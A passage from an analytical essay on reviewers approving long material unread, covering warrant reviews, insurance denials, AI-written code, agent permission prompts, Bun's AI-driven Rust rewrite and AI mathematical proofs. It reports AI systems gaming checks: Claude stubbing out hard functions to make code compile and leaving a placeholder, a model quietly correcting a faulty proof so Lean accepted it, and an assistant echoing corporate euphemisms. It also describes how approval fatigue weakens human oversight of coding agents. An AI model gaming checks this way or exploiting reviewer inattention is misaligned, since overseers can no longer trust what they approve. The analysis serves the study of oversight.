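The Utah courts reject the study's conclusions. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes their statement that they pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make the suggested corrections. By the courts' own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

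KSL NewsRadio calls the study's figure an average, but it is a median, which a few very long reviews barely affect. The 12-minute and three-minute figures therefore conflict less than they seem to. The study's average was about nine minutes without the 17 longest reviews and almost 23 minutes with them. Utah Public Radio reported the same pattern in earlier Utah data, where the average was about eight minutes but judges approved nearly 60 per cent of warrants in under three.

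A more serious objection is that some long reviews may have been recorded as short ones. Some judges said the software had thrown them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the timing. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no sign of this, but they admit that it probably wouldn't show up in their version of the data. In their statement, as KSL reported it, the courts didn't specify which inaccuracies they had found.

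### What judges caught

Judges refused 6 per cent of first submissions, and officers withdrew another 4 per cent. Judges later approved about 70 per cent of the applications that failed the first time, and one officer submitted the same application 17 times. Presumably many officers corrected what the judge had objected to, so the review improved some of the warrants included in the final approval rate of 98 per cent.

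Judges also took more than twice as long over a typical denial as over a typical approval. The table of outcomes implies that they denied at most 3 per cent of the applications they decided within about two and a half minutes, and at least 8 per cent of those they spent longer on. Careful reading probably exposes faults, but the figures don't prove it, because a judge who spots a problem will slow down to look again and must then give a reason for the denial, which also takes time. Utah keeps refused applications for at most a few months, so the researchers could not check whether the faults were real or whether refused affidavits were simply longer.

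To see whether judges missed faults, the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and a sample of 40 approved within a minute. They thought most approvals were justified but found several with thin or overbroad grounds. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector", without naming its owner. Read literally, the warrant covered any phone of that description. The error probably did no harm, but a careful reader would have noticed it. The researchers don't report how often faults occurred in each sample, so their examples don't show that fast approvals had more of them.

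Even a careful reader can miss a lie in a warrant application. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a search. The judge had signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes, an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds each, which is close to the usual speed in Utah. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the application contained little or no evidence to justify entering without knocking, which a careful judge could have noticed. But investigators also concluded that an officer had lied under oath, and spending longer on the affidavit alone would not necessarily have exposed a plausible lie.

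### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal company records that a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors used it to approve the denial of more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

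The doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 denials, an average of 1.2 seconds each. An average reader takes in about five words in that time. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Even if that doctor had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, they would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches, so it doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a particular claim. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said that denying 50 claims at a time took ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Nobody can have studied a medical file that quickly, and the doctors could decide without opening one, so how often they opened the files matters more than how long they took. The Utah judges had at least opened the affidavits, and the dispute there is about how much they read.

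The denials could still be correct. If a plan never pays for a certain test with a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly, and a doctor who read the file might reach the same answer. Cigna defends the system on similar grounds, saying it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that in court Cigna called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

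The patients allege, among other things, that Cigna's policies promise a medical director will decide whether care is medically necessary, when in practice the directors don't review the claims. If that is true, patients did not get the individual judgement the policies described, even where the denial was correct.

No court has decided whether it is true. At the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the suit go ahead. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he found that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim for denied benefits, but he allowed them to amend it. Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026. Cigna had produced nearly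 2.1 million pages by then, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the two sides had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

ProPublica reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents about the system, joining several state and federal regulators who were looking into it. The committee's chair pointed to Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public health insurance system for older Americans. Patients in those plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded, so a second review reversed around 16 per cent of all refusals. Reviewers can therefore catch errors when someone asks them to look again, but patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal, and they may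 add information that the first reviewer lacked. The figures also concern advance authorisation rather than PxDx, and the chair said only that they might illustrate Cigna's other business.

### Data that would separate skill from neglect

High approval rates can't settle whether reviewers are reading. If reviewers never refuse a good application, then

denial rate = share of applications with a serious fault × share of those faults that reviewers catch

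A denial rate of 6 per cent could mean that 6 per cent of applications were faulty and judges caught them all, or that 30 per cent were faulty and judges caught a fifth. Review times narrow the possibilities only when they are too short for the reviewer to have read anything, as at Cigna and in the fastest Utah cases.

An independent check of the decisions would help far more. Experienced judges could reread a random sample of approved warrants without knowing how long the first judge had taken, then compare the error rates of fast and slow approvals. If 2 per cent of slow approvals and 6 per cent of fast ones were faulty, the audit would need about 370 of each to detect the difference reliably, many more than the 40 fast approvals the researchers read. De Figueiredo and colleagues propose similar audits, in which judges review samples of past decisions with colleagues, prosecutors and defence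 lawyers. They advise against a mandatory timer, which would keep officers waiting without ensuring that the judge read anything. In Javed and Shehab's study, making participants wait three seconds before they could approve a request did not help them learn more.

An easier test would use police records of what each search found. If searches that judges approved in 40 seconds turned up the expected evidence as often as searches they approved in ten minutes, the speed would look more like skill. But a search can succeed even if the judge had no proper grounds for allowing it, so this test can't replace rereading the affidavits.

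The most direct way to test whether reviewers read what they approve is to plant faults for them to find, like a planted clause in terms of service. A court could slip warrant applications with known faults into the queue, cancel any resulting warrant before police could use it, and count how many faults each judge caught. An insurer could do the same with flagged claims whose files plainly justify payment, and a software company could do it with faulty code written by AI. Because the organisers would already know the right answers, the result would not depend on guesses about how fast a competent reviewer reads.

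## Approving code and actions produced by AI

Software developers routinely approve work before it takes effect, and AI now produces more of that work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31 per cent of developers used AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59 per cent did. A coding agent is a program that carries out a whole task, including writing files and running commands. Its user may have to approve both the finished code and the actions the agent asks to take along the way. The code is long and the requests are short, but an agent can produce either faster than a person can read it.

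### How long it takes to review code

Developers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read before it is merged (added to the program). A reviewer can comment on it, ask for changes or simply approve it.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied how review speed affects the defects found. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, by developers using the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own code. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. Speed still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in developers' ability.

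Two hundred lines an hour is 18 seconds a line, long enough for an average adult to read about 70 words of ordinary prose. Few lines of code are that long, so reviewers at this speed spend most of their time working out what the code does. A case study on CMCrossroads, a website for software engineers, allows up to 500 lines an hour. It recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, because reviewers find fewer defects as the amount of code grows.

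Both rates may be too fast for code from an agent. Kemerer and Paulk's developers were reviewing programs they had written. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding other people's changes. Developers also found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review, and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

### A company that doubled its output

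In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-written. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times, to AI because other things at the company changed over the same months, but reviewers had to deal with the full increase.

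| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines in a pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Lines changed per developer a month | 5,246 | 12,505 |
| Hours to review those lines at 200 an hour | 26 | 63 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
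| Pull requests that AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

If every developer reviewed as much code as they produced, at Kemerer and Paulk's rate, reviewing would have taken about a sixth of a 160-hour working month before the target and nearly two-fifths by April 2026. These estimates are somewhat high because the lines include deletions and automatically generated files, but they roughly show how much the load grew.

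The company did not find those extra hours. Its pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers, and late in the period it began approving some pull requests automatically.

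An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, because a sound change may need no comment. But after adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests attracted about 9 per cent more comments than the same developers' other pull requests, which suggests that reviewers aren't commenting less because AI writes better code. Reviewers were also about as likely to look at AI-written pull requests as at others from the same month. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected all code, which fits a shortage of reviewing time better than unusual trust in AI.

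AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, but people didn't necessarily spend 20 per cent longer reading them. Like time on page, this interval is an upper limit on reading time, because it includes hours when the pull request was waiting. Even in 2026, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received a human comment took about 73 hours or more from the first edit to the end, far longer than anyone would have spent reading them.

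### What flat revert rates show

The company's usual measures of quality changed little. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, often because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. He and colleagues treat this as essentially flat, though the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

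These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the half-reviewed code had often broken the product, developers would probably have had to undo more of it. But the revert rate can stay flat while the number of problems grows. He and colleagues estimated that AI use increased reverts per developer 1.4 times and all pull requests 1.8 times, so the same number of people had more faulty code to deal with.

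A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased 2.6 times, faster than any other kind the researchers identified. The researchers couldn't tell whether these pull requests fixed old faults or new ones, so they checked what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. Developers who had merged an AI-written one were 5.3 percentage points more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same collection of code, but also 4.8 points more likely to follow it with a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. This test counts only repairs by the original author, so it misses faults that a colleague fixed.

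He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. AI also began writing most of the company's code only towards the end of the study, so problems that develop slowly had few months to appear.

It is unclear why reverts didn't rise when the share of pull requests with human comments almost halved. AI reviewers may have caught the problems that people used to catch. Human reviewers may never have prevented many reverts. Or reverts may be too rough a measure to show the harm. Planting faults in pull requests, as suggested for courts and insurers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

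Research on other projects is mixed. According to He and colleagues' summary, agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but are accepted less often, and developers rewrite agents' code more. But a controlled experiment found no penalty for developers who later had to build on code written with AI's help. The faster merging seems to contradict the 20 per cent delay at the company, but the comparisons may differ. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Elsewhere, agents' pull requests could merge faster just because agents handle simpler jobs.

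All this comes from one company, which adopted AI early and put no limit on what its developers spent on AI tools. He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Its review problems may also be unusually severe, since a company that produces less extra code has less to review.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

A coding agent can do things that leave no trace in the finished code, such as deleting a file or reading a password, so a reviewer of the pull request wouldn't see them. Agents therefore ask permission as they work. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

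Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure from the company of 93 per cent. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of prompt, so they aren't firm evidence that approval has become more common.

We should expect even careful users to approve most of the commands, since most are routine. Users reject plans for the whole task much more often, 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan is mostly in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants. But users may also reject a reasonable plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

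Anthropic also tested whether people would approve a dangerous command. Nobody has reported a similar test of Utah's judges or Cigna's doctors. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

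If ordinary users refused only dangerous commands, and caught 13.6 per cent of them as the testers did, the 3 per cent refusal rate would mean that 22 per cent (3 ÷ 13.6) of all the prompts they see are dangerous. That is implausible, so most refusals probably concern harmless commands that weren't what the user wanted.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would differences between testers, because those who approve everything quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random.

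Like NameDrop's participants, the testers had nothing to lose. They were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about human reviewers, because the same announcement made automatic checking the default for many customers. The company says its checking software blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the testers' result is broadly in line with Javed and Shehab's experiments, in which most people also approved a suspicious request.

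Users also see fewer prompts as they gain experience. An Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic describes this as a "steady accumulation of trust". The share may also have risen because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it long before their 750th session. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though the technology news site The Decoder describes the difference as small. Some of them may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

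According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The 97 per cent therefore comes only from people who still saw prompts, who are probably more cautious than those who had turned them off.

### Why careful reviewers approve without looking

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

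A developer who approves requests to read ordinary files without studying them, but studies every request to delete one, would count among the 61 per cent and might be allocating attention sensibly. But the figure may be too low, because people tend to overstate how much they read and the researchers discarded 251 responses that were completed too quickly. Any real developers among those 251 may well have been the least careful readers who responded.

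Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risk evidently didn't lead them to review more closely. Heavy use of agents could also explain the relationship, since people who use agents more approve more requests and come across more incidents. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

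*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions about AI agents, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. The study also found that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, because the lists of changes, logs and records of reasoning that practitioners often rely on give them more to read. It recommends highlighting important or unexpected actions and the resources the agent used.

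Some approval prompts don't give users the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few reports in both groups. Prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command may run a long script, and the person approving it sees only the script's name.

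The prompt works like a clickwrap agreement, because the text that matters is somewhere else. To check the command properly, a user would have to open the script and review it at about 200 lines an hour, and Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some changes are too large for anyone to read in the time available. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by its creator Jarred Sumner (2026), describes translating it from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly to prevent a type of memory error that kept causing crashes. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner did much of the work with a then-unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. His account is therefore partly a description of his employer's product.

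The original program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. He merged the result 11 days after starting, as one pull request that added 1,009,272 lines. The table shows how long one person would take to review this much code.

| What to review | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Hours at 500 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many lines as the original program | 535,496 | 2,677 | 1,071 |
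| The Rust code in July 2026 | About 780,000 | 3,900 | 1,560 |
| Everything the pull request added | 1,009,272 | 5,046 | 2,019 |

The smallest of these amounts, at Kemerer and Paulk's rate, is about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. The 11 days contained only 264 hours, including nights. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take six and a half hours to review at the same rate.

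Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand, which is roughly 5,400 hours in total. Reviewing every added line at the careful rate would have taken almost as long. With that review, using AI would have saved little human time. The reviewers would probably still have missed many faults, since Kemerer and Paulk's developers found only somewhat more than half of theirs.

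Sumner relied mainly on tests instead. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. He merged the new version only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he made sure the system was running the tests and not skipping them. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, also rejects code with many of the memory errors he wanted to remove. It reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, which Claude had to fix.

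Two AI reviewers also checked each change. Sumner read the guide that told Claude how to translate the code, monitored the output and compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side, but he doesn't say how much he compared. When he found a recurring fault, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, which let him fix the fault in many places after reading a few examples of it. For example, when Claude was replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get parts of the program to compile, he added a rule for the AI reviewers to reject such workarounds.

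The new Rust version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig version performed a necessary step inside a check that always ran. Rust removes that kind of check from the released program, so it removed the step too. Someone comparing the two versions would have seen nearly identical lines, and would have needed to know this difference between the languages to notice the fault.

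Another fault was much easier to see. Claude had written 64 where the original program used 2,048, and noted in a comment that the number was a stand-in until a later stage of the work. The stand-in stayed in the merged code and cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. Anyone who read the comment would have known that the line was unfinished, but it was one line among a million, and neither the tests nor the two AI reviewers had stopped it.

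By July, Sumner's team had fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a Bun version number newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the Rust version. The 19 faults are those found within eight weeks of the merge. As with the revert rates, the count leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

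## Overseeing material too long to read in full

Nobody could have read Bun's million new lines in the eleven days before Sumner merged them. As AI writes more of the contracts, reports, proofs and programs that people must approve, more reviewers will face material too long to read in full, and the reading studies suggest that many will approve it anyway.

### From consumers to overseers

The argument has three premises: people often approve long documents without reading them, their approval looks the same in the records as that of someone who read every word, and AI can easily make documents longer. If all three are true, organisations will collect records of human approval for AI material that no human has examined.

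The evidence that people approve without reading is strongest for consumers, since the software logs, the NameDrop experiments and the stunts all show it. There is less evidence about paid reviewers. Cigna's doctors and Anthropic's testers approved things they can hardly have considered, but the typical Utah judge may have read the important parts of the affidavit. Nobody knows how often professionals approve things without reading them.

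Records of approval rarely show whether someone read the material. A clickwrap agreement records only that someone clicked, and a pull request approved without comment looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on it or a second. Utah's software is unusual because it records when a judge opened each application, and without those times nobody could have questioned the reviews. People who weren't involved in an approval, such as a patient whose claim an insurer denies, have to trust that the reviewer read the material.

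Writing has usually taken far longer than reading, so an author's time limited how much a reader received. AI removes that limit. The Leiden Declaration, which 16 researchers drafted and hundreds of mathematicians signed in 2026, warns that AI models produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts more pressure on reviewers. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, said in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* that inaccurate AI drafts "are cheap to produce" and that later work could build on their errors. AI can also shorten a text, so it doesn't make longer documents inevitable. Privacy policies more than tripled in length between 2000 and 2021 without its help.

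The main objection is that reviewers are not like consumers. They usually know the subject, have a duty to look, and can refuse. A shopper who refuses a bad licence changes nothing unless many others do the same, which is why the informed minority failed to protect software buyers. A single reviewer can stop a project, so reviewers have more reason to read. Utah's judges refused 6 per cent of first submissions, which shows that they did not approve everything automatically.

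Reviewers may also be right to rely on evidence other than reading. Someone who approves a program because it passed thorough tests may know more about whether it works than someone who read the code. The reputation of a source is also evidence. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 AI garbage. He said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

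This objection shows that approval can be worth something even if the reviewer hasn't read everything. But it doesn't help reviewers who neither read the material nor checked anything else. Cigna's doctors did not open the files despite their expertise and duty. Relying on reputation also works only if somebody keeps checking. If every reviewer trusts an AI developer because of its past successes, nobody will notice when the quality falls. Reviewers therefore need a way to use limited time that still gives them a reason to approve or refuse.

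### Reading a random sample

Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes for a 50,000-word document that contains one bad passage. At 250 words a minute, they can read 7,500 words, or 15 per cent. If they choose what to read at random, they have a 15 per cent chance of finding the bad passage. The chance improves over several documents of the same kind. If s is the share the reviewer reads and each of n documents has one bad passage, then

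chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For ten documents this is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent.

| Time and reading speed | Share read | Chance of finding the bad passage in one document | Chance of finding at least one in ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes at 122 words a minute | 7% | 7% | 53% |
| 30 minutes at 250 words a minute | 15% | 15% | 80% |
| 60 minutes at 250 words a minute | 30% | 30% | 97% |

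The slowest speed, from students who studied psychology texts carefully in 1931, may be the most realistic for a reviewer who starts in the middle of an unfamiliar document and has to work out the context.

Sampling is therefore a good way to judge a steady supply of documents from the same source, but it cannot reliably show that any one of them is sound. The reviewer would still miss the bad passage in a particular document 85 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, they would have to read 95 per cent of the document, which takes 190 minutes. If only one document in ten has a bad passage, the reviewer would have to sample about 200 documents, which takes 100 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one bad passage.

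The calculation also holds only if the reviewer recognises a bad passage on reading it. Some faults are contradictions between two statements many pages apart, and a reviewer who samples 15 per cent of the text will see both statements only about 2 per cent of the time. The calculation does not cover omissions, because no passage contains them.

Reviewers who skim also read a small share of the text, but, like Duggan and Payne's skimmers, they favour the openings of pages and paragraphs, so what they read depends on the author's headings and layout. If a reviewer always reads the first 15 per cent of each section and the bad passages always come later, the chance of finding one is zero, however many documents the reviewer skims. Reading a random 15 per cent of each document would give an 80 per cent chance over ten documents. The author need not intend this. An AI system trained on reviewers'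 approval could learn to write reassuring openings because reviewers respond to them.

A random sample avoids the problem, provided the reviewer chooses the passages after the author has finished and the author cannot predict the choice. Some of the sampled passages will be unimportant, so a sensible reviewer would also read the parts where a mistake would do the most harm. But if the reviewer spends 20 of the 30 minutes on those parts, the random sample shrinks to 5 per cent of the document, and the chance of finding a bad passage elsewhere in ten documents falls to 40 per cent.

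### AI summaries and AI reviewers

An AI system can read all 50,000 words, so a reviewer could ask it for a summary or a list of problems. Privacy policies are a useful test of this approach because researchers have compared AI systems' answers about them with the text.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared two general-purpose language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5, with six specialised programs on ten privacy policies. The tasks included finding contradictions, checking compliance with regulations and summarising. The language models performed well on a broad range of tasks that had previously needed specialised software, though ten policies is a small sample.

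AI can also catch what people miss. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* compared researchers' answers to four questions about online shops' policies with a language model's. The two agreed more than 80 per cent of the time on three of the questions. Some of the disagreements came from the model's mistakes, including readings that were too literal, but others came from the researchers' mistakes. People tended to overlook statements when the policy was long or when the company had put them in an irrelevant section.

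*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) examined 368 answers that an AI assistant gave to users' questions about privacy policies. Only five contained invented information, such as a claim that PayPal undergoes external audits of its anonymisation, which the policy didn't mention. In 12 answers, the assistant repeated the policy's own flattering language. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), which appears to describe the same study, gives an example in which the assistant reassured a user that TikTok shares data mainly with "trusted partners". It also lists 12 omissions. In one, a user asked how the policy communicated something, and the assistant replied that the relevant sections explained it.

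Omissions were only 3 per cent of the answers, but they are the hardest errors to notice because a reviewer has to read the original to find them. A reviewer can check an invented claim by asking for the passage that supports it. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that a model may leave out users' rights, how long a company keeps data or the conditions for sharing it, in an answer that still looks complete. People may trust such answers too much. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment with a phone contract, the summary table made people more confident without improving their total score.

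It therefore matters who controls the summariser. An assistant that repeats a company's euphemisms helps the company even if nobody designed it to, and a company that supplies its own assistant can also choose which topics it raises. When an AI system wrote the document, a summary from the same system may contain the same mistakes. A reviewer is safer using a model from a different developer and asking it specific questions, such as which clauses let the other party change the price. But the reviewer will still find only the kinds of problem they thought to ask about.

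AI reviewers that approve or block commands or code have a mixed record. Anthropic says its checking software blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in its test, while human testers refused 13.6 per cent. If the software and the humans made mistakes independently, adding human review would raise the share caught to only about 90.5 per cent. But Bun's two AI reviewers let through a number that was labelled in the code as a placeholder.

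AI systems sometimes give conflicting answers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about results that another OpenAI model had produced. Its reply called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The result may still be correct, and someone who can't follow the proof has no way to tell which model is right.

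### What a machine-checked proof leaves to read

Mathematicians have a stronger tool in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts Lean can know that a theorem is true without reading its proof, however long the proof is. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in 249 pages, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Someone who wanted to know only whether the results were true could read the ten formal statements and the definitions they depended on.

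On 6 October OpenAI published a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro. One person checking a manuscript a day, which is very fast for a research proof, would need almost three working years to check them all.

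Even finding the relevant manuscripts takes work. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo said that just going through the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, was overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

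About 42 per cent of the main results had one. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on the wrong sign. The case also suggests that reviewers should first check the results that others build on, since errors there do more damage.

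Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof, though the others also need some reading. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Leonardo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, says in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) that this will remain a human responsibility. Buzzard adds that Lean's libraries lack much of mathematics. AI systems must therefore write many definitions themselves, and if one is wrong, Lean may correctly verify a theorem about something else.

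A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model quietly replaced them with the correct ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had verified the proof might have believed the faulty version.

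The three researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One step in the written proof limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version uses a different argument and needs five, so it proves something weaker. GPT-6 Astra found this mismatch in under three and a half minutes, but the researchers had already told it which step they suspected, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problem in the whole paper.

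Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative step in other work, since Lean never checked that version, but not to someone who cares only whether the theorem is true.

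Lean cannot establish that a result is new or important either. At the Stanford symposium, the Fields medallist Terence Tao proposed a more demanding standard, which is that someone can give a talk about the proof and answer questions. An advisory group of mathematicians made a similar distinction in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which has separate rules for papers that no human yet understands. The group asks AI companies to provide a Lean proof where possible, state clearly which results lack one, and report how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. Providing this information takes the company little effort and helps readers decide where to spend their time.

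OpenAI took a more cautious approach with a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page text private while five physicists decide whether they believe it. This spares mathematicians from reading a proof that may be wrong, but it stops anyone else from finding any errors.

Few documents that people approve can be checked with anything like a Lean proof. Programs can be tested, but tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. In a contract or a policy report, software can check the arithmetic and confirm that quotations match their sources, but it can't prove that the advice is good.

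### Shorter documents and fewer approvals

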